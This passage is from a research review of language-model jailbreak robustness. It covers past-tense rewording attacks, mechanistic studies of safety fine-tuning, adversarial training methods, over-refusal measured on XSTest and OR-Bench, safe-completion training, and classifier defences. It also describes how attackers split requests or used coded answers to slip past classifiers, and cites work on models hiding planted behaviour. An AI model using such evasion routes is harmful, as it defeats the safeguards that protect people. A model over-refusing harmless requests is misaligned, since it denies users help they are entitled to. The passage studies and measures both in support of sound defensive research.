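The differences between topics also suggest that models relied on surface cues. For most models, the rewording worked almost every time on requests about hacking and fraud, but less often on requests about harassment and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think this is because requests about harassment and sexual content contain more telltale words, which remain when the tense changes.

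Recognising that a request might be harmful did not always lead a model to refuse it. The attack success rate against OpenAI's o1-preview, whose training included reasoning about usage policies, rose from 2% to 78%. In successful attacks, the summary of its reasoning often included a note that the request might be harmful, and the model then treated it as a historical question. However, many of its answers were less useful to an attacker than the success rate suggests.

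Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 reworded versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed different amounts of ordinary conversation into the training data. The table also shows refusals of harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Refusals in the training data (%) | Attack success after rewording (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
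|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

The refusals carried over to new harmful requests, so the model had not memorised the examples. However, the test reworded requests in the same way as the training data, so it doesn't show whether the model would resist other kinds of rewording. The training data also had no harmless past-tense questions with helpful answers, so the model could have learned to treat the tense itself as a warning sign. Models trained only on the harmful examples from *WildTeaming at Scale* seem to have done this with the style of jailbreaks.

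These models date from 2024, and some newer ones hold up better. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, the most effective rewording raised GPT-5.5's compliance by only nine points, although that audit used different requests and a different judge. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues still cited this weakness as a reason for developing DAT.

### What SFT and DPO change inside a model

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial language to study why jailbreaks get past safety training. Each request combines a task, such as designing, with an object, such as a bicycle or a bomb, and the combination determines whether the request is unsafe. They taught small models this language and then trained them to refuse unsafe requests with SFT, DPO or an unlearning method that also makes the bad answers less likely.

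For each input x, they compared the model's average activation a(x) with the averages for safe and unsafe inputs:

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_safe‖

τ is positive when x lies closer to the safe average. All three methods drove safe and unsafe inputs apart, and DPO and unlearning did so more than SFT. The researchers traced the separation to small changes in the weights of the later layers. If ΔW is the difference between a layer's weights after and before safety training, ΔW had a large effect on the activations of unsafe inputs and almost none on those of safe inputs.

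Jailbreaks avoided this mechanism. The researchers built several kinds, including requests that mixed a safe task with an unsafe one and requests that used task words missing from the safety data. Against the DPO model, the jailbreaks succeeded between 31.5% and 97.2% of the time. The activations of successful jailbreaks lay close to those of safe inputs, and ΔW barely affected them. Safety training had in effect added a filter for inputs whose activations look unsafe, which a jailbreak can bypass by changing those activations.

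The researchers also changed the strength of the filter by setting the layer's weights to W + α × ΔW, where W is the weights before safety training and ΔW is the change made by training. An α of 1 gives the trained model. Raising α above 1 made the SFT model more robust to jailbreaks without harming its answers to safe inputs. This suggests that SFT had learned a weaker version of a useful change, and that DPO did better partly because it learned a stronger one.

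Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B showed similar clusters, but that comparison was between pretrained and chat models, which differ in much more than safety training. Jain and colleagues also analysed only successful jailbreaks, and one would expect a prompt that the model answers to resemble other prompts it answers. Later work found jailbreaks that suppress the model's refusal signal while its harmfulness signal stays strong, so an attack can also work without making the model represent a harmful prompt as safe.

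Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, examined larger models. They fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with SFT, with SFT on written safety reasoning, and with ORPO, a relative of DPO. They then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts, one component at a time, to find which parts of each model affected refusal. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

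| Model and training | WildJailbreak prompts | StrongREJECT requests, plain and in six disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 |
| ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 |
| SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 |
| ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 |
| ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 |

In all three models, the directions separating harmful from harmless prompts after SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction after SFT with reasoning. Reasoning also spread the signal more gradually across the layers of Llama and Qwen, while SFT and ORPO concentrated it in the middle layers. Reasoning made the largest internal difference by this measure, yet it hardly changed the success rate of WildJailbreak prompts on Llama and Qwen. ORPO stayed closer to SFT internally but was much more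 robust. A large internal change evidently does not guarantee robustness to differently worded prompts.

ORPO's lower rates compared with SFT may come partly from the training data. SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, whereas ORPO used 11,179 prompts matched from a safety dataset. Nguyen and colleagues also found that 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance when they ran the same ORPO model twice, which is a reason for some caution about small internal differences.

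DPO and ORPO can change refusals in different ways. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) used each method to train a safe model towards harmful behaviour and examined which words its later layers favoured. DPO turned apologies into hesitant words such as "not" and "sure" but did not make the model unsafe, while ORPO replaced the refusals with harmful content. The paper attributes this difference to the SFT term in ORPO's loss, which, unlike DPO's loss, specifies what to write.

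### How much safety the last layer can carry

Refusing a plain request may require no change at all to most of the network. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze every layer of the pretrained Llama 2 except the last, which turns the model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. They then trained that layer to match the predictions of the chat version:

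scores = (W + ΔW) × f(x)

Here f(x) is the output of the frozen layers, W is the last layer's original weights, and ΔW is the only part that changes. Any knowledge this version uses must already be in f(x).

The share of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 66% to 0% for the 7B model and from 80% to 0% for the 13B model, matching the chat versions. Mathematics scores improved less, rising from 3.7% to 14.0% for the 7B model, compared with 23.0% for its chat version. The chat and pretrained models differed most in about the first ten tokens of an answer, and the new last layer reproduced those differences almost completely.

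This version of Llama is shallow in the sense that its safety is confined to one layer, but it still has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It must do so using information from the frozen layers, which could be about harm itself or about words associated with it. The experiment shows that pretraining had already given the model most of what it needs to refuse plain requests. It doesn't show that the real chat model stores its safety in the last layer, and it didn't test jailbreaks.

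In some models, refusal does seem to be concentrated in the late layers. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained small models to refuse a simple copying task and found that the last two layers produced most of the refusal behavior.

### Harmful answers behind a refusal

A refusal is only one of the answers a model could have given. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measure the probability of the harmful alternatives:

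H_L(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every continuation y of L tokens that a judge marks as harmful

There are too many continuations to check them all, so the researchers followed only the most likely ones. At each step they kept the most likely token, and also the second most likely if the first had less than 99% of the probability. Eight steps give at most 256 continuations. The researchers counted the discarded continuations as unknown, so any harmful ones among them add nothing to the measured value.

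Four models with ordinary safety training were tested on 100 JailbreakBench requests, first in plain form and then in 18 fixed disguises. The table gives harmful probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. For the disguised requests, it shows the value for the disguise that scored highest.

| Model | Harmful answers when always choosing the likeliest token (%) | Harmful probability, plain request | Requests broken by any disguise (%) | Harmful probability, worst disguise |
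|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0.211 | 100 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0 | 0.004 | 100 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0.004 | 100 | 0.907 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.002 | 76.7 | 0.144 |

All four models look perfectly safe in the first column, but their hidden probability of harm on plain requests differs about a hundredfold. If each model's probability were the same for every request, ten independent tries would produce at least one harmful continuation 91% of the time with Mistral and 2% of the time with Llama. Both Qwen models have a low probability of harm on plain requests but a higher one than Mistral under the worst disguise, so the value for a plain request doesn't show how a model will respond to a disguised one.

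To check the measure against real answers, the researchers put 30 of the requests in all 18 disguises and sampled 100 answers to each version. Disguises with higher measured probabilities tended to succeed more often, with rank correlations from 0.53 for Llama to 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B. Choosing the disguise with the highest measured probability for each request gave success rates 2.6 to 7.4 times those of a random choice.

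A judge that sees only eight tokens is mostly assessing whether the answer has begun to comply, so the measure can't distinguish a model that would stop complying at the twentieth token from one that would continue. Kapoor and colleagues also included no models trained with DAT, ASD or circuit breakers, for which a comparison would be especially informative.

### Whether a shallow rule is good enough

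One objection to much of this evidence is that depth doesn't matter if the model refuses every time. A user who can write only the prompt can't supply the start of the answer, so a stock sentence protects the model as well as a thoughtful refusal would. The results for Qwen support this view. The version trained with DAT and then ASD gave the most repetitive replies of any model tested and had the lowest best-of-all attack success rate, at 1%. On Llama, circuit breakers and LAT left the replies varied, and the five attacks still succeeded on nearly every request.

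The reply works for two of the four meanings of depth. If a rule always fires, the model never needs to recover, and the rule can be in any layer. But to fire on every harmful request, the rule has to cover wordings absent from training, and to leave harmless requests alone, it has to respond to actual harm rather than harmful-sounding words. The 1% result comes largely from attack families that the model had trained on. A rule can also appear reliable because the tests miss the cases where it fails. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) found that adversarial training taught a model to hide a planted behaviour instead of unlearning it.

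Models need to be even more reliable against attackers who keep trying. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that ordinary safety training increased the effort needed for attacks with very long prompts, but did not change how success grew with further effort. It would help if a model could recover by refusing to continue after it had started to comply. Suppose a refusal rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each try, and the model never recovers. An attacker with 1,000 independent tries then has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer. If the model recovered nine times out of ten, the chance would be about 10%.

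## What robustness costs in refused harmless requests

No attack can succeed against a model that refuses every request, and robustness training can come close to producing such a model. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with one round of ASD and no benign anchor, the model answered none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell only from 63.8% to 63.0%.

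Knowledge tests miss refusals of harmless requests because their questions rarely look harmful and the model only has to pick an option. Other ordinary tests miss them too. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two existing defences, Self-Reminder and RPO. Models using them refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and programming questions on average, but the defences raised refusals on XSTest by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also found that defended models consistently refused a larger share of XSTest's harmless prompts than of ordinary conversation prompts.

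### XSTest results for the compared methods

Both studies that ran the five-attack comparison also tested their models on XSTest. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each model answered. A dash means the study did not test that model.

| Model and method | Hu and colleagues | Akhondzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 66.0 | 80.0 |
| CAT | 46.4 | – |
| LAT | 44.4 | 52.8 |
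| Circuit breakers | 67.2 | 79.2 |
| MixAT plus optimised text | 45.6 | – |
| DAT | 46.4 | 42.4 |
| ASD | – | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 74.8 | 84.0 |
| CAT | 54.4 | – |
| MixAT plus optimised text | 38.8 | – |
| DAT | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| ASD | – | 31.2 |
| DAT, then two rounds of ASD | – | 35.2 |

The original Llama scored 66% in one study and 80% in the other with the same weights, so the difference must come from how the researchers ran or graded the test. This also changes how much a method appears to lower the score. Hu and colleagues found that DAT lowered Llama's score by 20 points, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues found a drop of 38, so only scores within the same column can be safely compared.

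The circuit-breaker scores aren't comparable with the others, because that model trained on XSTest.

With 250 prompts, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six points. ASD and DAT are therefore level on Llama, but ASD's extra refusals of harmless requests on Qwen are too many to be due to chance.

### Which harmless prompts the models refuse

XSTest groups its harmless prompts into ten categories of 25. The next table gives the percentage that Qwen refused in seven of them.

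| Category | Original | DAT | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 8 | 20 | 68 |
| Figurative language | 4 | 28 | 64 |
| Violent words about a harmless target | 4 | 36 | 80 |
| Violent words in a safe setting, such as a game | 12 | 88 | 92 |
| Definitions | 0 | 76 | 92 |
| Historical events | 0 | 56 | 44 |
| Public information about people | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The first row includes harmless uses of "kill". The original model refused two of these 25 prompts, and the ASD model refused 17. Akhondzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the ASD model reacts to surface cues, though they note that such errors don't show what it has learned internally. The refusal rate hardly changed for questions about public information, which contain fewer alarming words.

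The two methods also produced different kinds of refusal. Across the whole test, the DAT version of Qwen gave 112 flat refusals and 11 indirect ones, while the ASD version gave one flat refusal and 169 indirect ones. Some of the indirect refusals contained what the user needed. In one case, the ASD model called ending a Python process inappropriate and then listed the commands to do it. XSTest's count therefore somewhat overstates how much information ASD withheld, although an unjustified warning is still a fault.

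*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports that its safety-trained model refused 1.86% of 913 hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 1.33% for the model it started from. These figures count only answers that open like a stock refusal, so they could miss most refusals like those of the ASD model.

### What the benign anchor prevents

To measure the effect of an anchor of ordinary conversations, Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained four versions of Llama for one round on the same attacks. Two used ASD and two used SFT, and one of each pair included the anchor. All figures are percentages.

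| Training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Best-of-all attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.0 | 100 |
| ASD with anchor | 75.6 | 98 |
| ASD without anchor | 0.0 | 1 |
| SFT with anchor | 40.4 | 51 |
| SFT without anchor | 1.2 | 4 |

Without the anchor, both methods taught the model to refuse almost everything. However, the anchored ASD model was barely more robust than the original after one round. The experiment shows that the anchor prevents this excessive refusal, but not that an anchored model can be as robust as an unanchored one.

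Further rounds made the model more robust but less helpful. In the main ASD experiment, which used slightly different settings for Llama, the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered fell from 73.2% after one round to 44.0% after seven. Qwen's share fell from 70.0% after one round to 31.2% after five. With SFT, even the anchored Llama answered only 6.8% after two rounds.

One likely reason is that the anchor penalises changes only on the prompts it contains. Ordinary conversations seldom mention killing or explosives, so most training examples with such words are attacks that the model must refuse.

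### Whether safer models have to refuse more

Cui and colleagues found a strong correlation between safety and over-refusal across 32 models, which suggests that making a model safer usually makes it refuse more harmless prompts. Individual model families from 2023 and 2024 show the same pattern. Between the first and last tested versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version refused only 62% of toxic prompts. The hard-set rates overstate over-refusal in everyday use, because Cui and colleagues built the set from prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

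A model can become safer without refusing more harmless prompts, although the two were correlated in most developers' models. Two versions of GPT-4 Turbo refused 12% to 13% of the hard harmless prompts, about the same as the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but were much safer on toxic prompts.

The trade-off between safety and helpfulness also varies. Cui and colleagues instructed several models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate then rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 on harmless ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10. *TERM* (2026) describes a defence applied while the model runs. On three models, it had both the highest defence rate and the lowest over-refusal of the methods compared, which couldn't happen if every gain in safety brought a fixed loss of helpfulness.

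### A better boundary or broader refusal

A robust model that refuses more harmless prompts may only have become more cautious, or it may also have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Suppose a model gives each prompt a suspicion score and refuses any that score above a threshold. It refuses 60% of disguised harmful requests and 10% of harmless lookalikes. After robustness training, it refuses 90% and 40%. Training may have improved the scores, but if the scores for both kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, simply lowering the original model's threshold would also produce refusal rates of about 90% and 40%. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) reports a similar result for external filters, where changing the threshold exchanged missed attacks for false alarms without improving the overall trade-off.

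To test whether some models resist more attacks simply because they refuse more requests, researchers adjust the models until they all answer the same share of harmless prompts, then compare their attack success rates. Any remaining difference can't come from a greater tendency to refuse those harmless prompts.

In Hu and colleagues' results on Llama, CAT, LAT, MixAT and DAT all answered between 44% and 47% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but their best-of-all attack success rates ranged from 94% for LAT to 36% for DAT, so DAT's advantage doesn't come from refusing more broadly. Increasing the number of natural training prompts per request from 1 to 16 also made the model more robust, while its XSTest score stayed around 40%. Both results depend heavily on attacks with natural prompts, which resemble DAT's own training data.

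The researchers then varied the strength of DAT's anchor and the number of attack steps in training, and plotted robustness to natural prompts against XSTest compliance. DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT across the tested range of compliance. When the researchers tuned DAT to answer nearly as many harmless prompts as the original model, it was still about as robust as the earlier adversarial training methods.

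That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because in the main comparison CAT withstood natural prompts on only 12% of requests and MixAT on 23%, compared with 68% for DAT. If those figures are a fair guide to the curve, restoring Llama's original helpfulness removes most of DAT's robustness. DAT seems to separate harmful from harmless requests better than CAT or MixAT, but its robustness also depends on refusing more requests.

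Akhondzadeh and colleagues' round-by-round results allow a similar comparison for ASD. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Best-of-all attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ASD, round 1 | 73.2 | 93 |
| ASD, round 3 | 60.0 | 34 |
| ASD, round 5 | 56.8 | 23 |
| ASD, round 7 | 44.0 | 8 |
| DAT | 42.4 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ASD, round 1 | 70.0 | 90 |
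| ASD, round 3 | 25.6 | 22 |
| ASD, round 5 | 31.2 | 14 |
| DAT | 50.0 | 44 |
| DAT, then one round of ASD | 42.4 | 13 |

On Llama, ASD's third round did better than DAT on both measures, so broader refusal can't explain its lead. Part of that lead may come from ASD's training on nearly every attack family in the test.

On Qwen, no ASD checkpoint with a full set of attack results answered close to 50% of the harmless prompts. Linear interpolation between rounds 1 and 3 puts ASD's attack success at about 59% when its compliance equals DAT's, compared with 44% for DAT. The estimate is rough, but it gives no evidence that ASD alone separates harmful from harmless prompts better than DAT on Qwen. Adding one round of ASD to the DAT model looks like a better tradeoff, since it cut attack success by 31 points and compliance by less than eight.

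These comparisons rank the robust models against one another. To find out how much they improved on the original, researchers would also need to make the original model refuse more, either by adding an instruction or by steering its activations towards refusal, and then attack it. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested refusal steering at three strengths and chose one that lowered the XSTest score by about 10 points. If a steered Llama that answered 44% of harmless prompts withstood attacks as well as the ASD model did, ASD would have achieved little beyond broader refusal.

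Models that comply equally often with harmless requests on one test may not do so on another. In *FalseReject* (2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B of 3.5% on a sample of OR-Bench, 8.8% on XSTest and 48.1% on their own harder test. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that models refuse harmless prompts far more often when the prompts are chosen to be closest to the boundary between compliance and refusal. An overall rate can also hide inconsistency, since a model may answer a harmless question but refuse a close paraphrase. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) proposes testing for this.

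### Training on harmless lookalikes

Developers can try to reduce refusals of harmless requests by training on harmless prompts that look harmful, as the Allen Institute did when it used WildJailbreak for Tülu 3. FalseReject provides about 15,000 such prompts with answers, in 44 categories, and a separate test set of 1,100 prompts that people checked.

One language model writes harmless prompts meant to look dangerous, and another judges whether they are dangerous. The process keeps a prompt only if at least one of four test models refuses it and a final check confirms that it is harmless. The training answers explain which readings of the prompt are safe, provide help with those, and warn about the others.

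Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. The table shows percentages for Llama 3 8B. A harmless prompt counts as answered if the model helps fully or partly, and a harmful request counts as handled safely if the model refuses or gives only safe partial help.

| Training data | Harmless OR-Bench hard prompts answered | Harmless FalseReject prompts answered | Harmful StrongREJECT requests handled safely |
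|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 44.6 | 57.4 | 99.4 |
| General instructions and FalseReject | 64.7 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| General reasoning | 98.3 | 97.3 | 38.3 |
| General reasoning and FalseReject | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

After training on FalseReject's data, the model without reasoning refused far fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe. The improvement was smaller on OR-Bench than on FalseReject's own test, whose prompts came from the same process as the training data. The reasoning model had answered nearly everything, including harmful requests, and training on the same kind of data made it safer.

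Safe partial help counts as a success for both harmful and harmless requests, so a model could score 100% in every column by giving every prompt the same cautious answer, with some general information and a warning. The perfect scores in the last row therefore don't prove that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The training also did little against jailbreaks. On Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced the success rate of attacks using optimised text from 51.5% to 45.5%, and that of an attack that evolves fluent prompts from 87.0% to 84.5%. Reducing over-refusal evidently didn't make the model easier to jailbreak, but lookalikes have to be used alongside robustness training, not instead of it.

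When Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama with ASD, half of the anchor data was ordinary conversations and half was harmless requests that look harmful, taken from FalseReject and a similar dataset. Their Qwen model's anchor had only ordinary conversations, and the model lost 53 points of helpfulness, compared with Llama's 36. Including the harmful-looking requests may have reduced the loss, but the Llama run also used a lower learning rate and an extra instruction for the teacher.

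### From refusals to safe completions

Models over-refuse partly because they are made to choose between answering and refusing. Training can also reward responses in between, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusal training depends too much on how a request sounds. For example, OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, gave full technical details in answer to a neutrally worded question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

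Safe-completion training instead judges the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s

where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s its safety, each from 0 to 1. A detailed but mostly unsafe answer with h = 1 and s = 0.2 earns 0.2. A flat refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, while a safe general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. The model therefore gains little from refusing when it could help safely.

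OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were otherwise trained the same way. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was at least about as safe as the refusal-trained one, whatever the user's intent, and its safe answers were more helpful. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because it gave explanations and alternatives instead of flat refusals.

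People compared answers to 2,000 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time. Of the released models, GPT-5 with thinking was safer than o3 (90% versus 85%) and was judged more helpful more often (56% versus 32%), but those models differ in much more than their safety training.

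GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less serious than o3's. On prompts about biological risks, a reasoning model that OpenAI used as a grader rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3.

These results from August 2025 are good evidence that a model can become more helpful on sensitive topics without becoming less safe in ordinary use. They are weaker evidence about robustness, because the prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic and no attacker searched for prompts that would break the trained models. Yuan and colleagues didn't report XSTest or OR-Bench scores, so their results can't be compared directly with those for DAT and ASD.

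## How much of a deployed system's robustness comes from training

Most of the attacks described so far targeted a model on its own, but users of a commercial service reach the model through software that can block a prompt, stop an answer partway or close an account. Even the most robust models in the five-attack comparison failed on some requests, so several leading developers don't rely on training alone. On one view, this software now provides most of a deployed system's robustness, and the choice of training method matters less than whether a good classifier checks the output.

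### How a classifier checks prompts and answers

A classifier is a separate model that scores text for harmfulness. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on example conversations that language models generate from a written description of allowed and forbidden content. In the original design, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an input classifier scores the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. The service stops the answer if its score passes a threshold.

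The original system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 additional refusals. It also increased compute use by 23%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two gaps in this design. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by splitting it into pieces that looked harmless separately. They could also have the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier didn't see. These attacks often made the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on a hard science test, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this type.

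Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. To save compute, they put a lighter classifier in front of it. This first stage screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the second stage, which makes the final decision. In the latest version, the first stage is a linear probe on activations that the model computes anyway, similar to the probe that Zou and colleagues compared with circuit breakers. This version uses less than a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs alone.

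Anthropic had people attack each successive system and offered bounties for success. The attackers looked for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful requests in a subject. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, attacks that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

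| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The exchange classifier appears to halve the vulnerability rate, but two vulnerabilities are too few to be sure. If the first two systems were equally robust, a gap this large in the exchange classifier's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The two-stage system had a similarly low rate, which makes a real improvement more likely, although its attackers faced different questions.

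The first two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison much, because earlier work at Anthropic had found that the classifiers affected the whole system's robustness most. This is the most direct statement by a developer that the outer layers matter more than training, but it applies only to one company's models and a narrow group of subjects.

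In over 1,700 hours of attacks on the latest version, nobody found a strategy that made the model answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. A determined expert could still break the system, because people working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### False alarms on ordinary and specialist traffic

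The latest system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where it recorded its decisions without acting on them. This figure isn't directly comparable with the results on XSTest, where DAT and ASD each lowered the helpfulness of Llama and Qwen by at least 20 percentage points. XSTest consists of prompts that sound dangerous, whereas most people who use Claude never mention weapons. The classifiers also cover far fewer subjects than safety training does. A fair comparison would run the classifiers on XSTest or count the DAT model's refusals in ordinary traffic.

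Biologists may encounter very different refusal rates from the average user. *RefusalBench* put the same biological research prompts to 19 leading models in May 2026, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's service as for the others, though with so few models the true ratio could be anywhere from 6 to 78. Some prompts concerned research with both peaceful and harmful uses, so not every refusal was a mistake.

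*RefusalBench* also attributes Anthropic's strict refusals mainly to the service rather than to the models' weights. Of those refusals, 99.8% carried the same safety-policy code, which is unusually clear evidence of what produced them. The refusal rates are therefore not a valid measure of Claude's safety training.

### Four leading systems under the same attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the nonprofit research group FAR.AI attacked four companies' systems through their public interfaces in the summer of 2026. The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks and combined these at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced attacker chose another 500 combinations. They used 360 harmful requests across five domains and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

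Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The random search cost $58 per jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts Grok's cheapest domain, cyberattacks, at $24. Timm and colleagues' second estimate, which includes the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable and discounts near-duplicates, is $102 to $206 per jailbreak for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Gemini is more expensive to jailbreak than Grok by both estimates, but it breaks for "under $300" only by the first.

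For Claude and GPT, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak of this kind, if one exists, would cost an attacker more than $14,000. This figure mainly reflects the size of the test. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would. The same $14,000 minimum applies to Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search also found nothing.

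These systems differed far less on requests without a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues put each of the 360 requests to each system ten times in this form. Grok complied at least once with 15 of them, and Claude with none. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each complied at least once with one, so a test without attacks would not have distinguished them.

Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each service blocked a plain request before the model wrote anything. The next table averages the results over their two equal-sized sets of requests and adds the second cost estimate for the two systems that broke.

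| Domain | Blocked, Claude Fable 5 (%) | Blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Blocked, Grok 4.5 (%) | Cost to break Gemini | Cost to break Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100 | 90 | 99 | 82 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | 100 | 88 | 0 | 0 | $581 | $206 |
| Chemical | 100 | 1 | 1 | 39 | $307 | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100 | 11 | 0 | 6 | $393 | $136 |
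| Explosives | 100 | 8 | 0 | 0 | $316 | $164 |

Biology is the only domain where all four services blocked most plain requests, and the only one where random search failed against all four. Gemini had almost no blocking elsewhere and was jailbroken in every other domain. This is good circumstantial evidence that filters matter. A comparison of two Grok versions also supports this. The expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, while the other four domains stayed about as weak or became weaker. A new biology filter could explain this change, but so could extra training on biology.

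Other rows don't fit this pattern as well. Grok's service blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was its easiest domain to break by the second estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked hardly any chemical requests, but the system still resisted attacks. Its training may have been strong enough, or a filter may have stopped harmful answers after the model began writing them, which these figures don't count. Claude's service blocked every plain request, so we can't tell from these figures how the model itself would have replied.

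### Attempts, monitoring and account bans

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, whereas the security company Gray Swan gathers adaptive ones through public competitions. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.9% of attempts to get help with biological weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in November 2026, as did 6.2% of attempts with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a contest that month with 24 models, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. These rates count any single success, which is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak.

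Monitoring and account bans protect a system by limiting the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt succeeded independently 2.9% of the time, an attacker with 50 attempts would have a 77% chance of at least one success. Closing the account after five attempts would cut this to 14% without changing the model or its filters. Attackers can open new accounts, so the benefit depends on how hard that is. Robustness tests usually exclude these measures because researchers need to make thousands of attempts.

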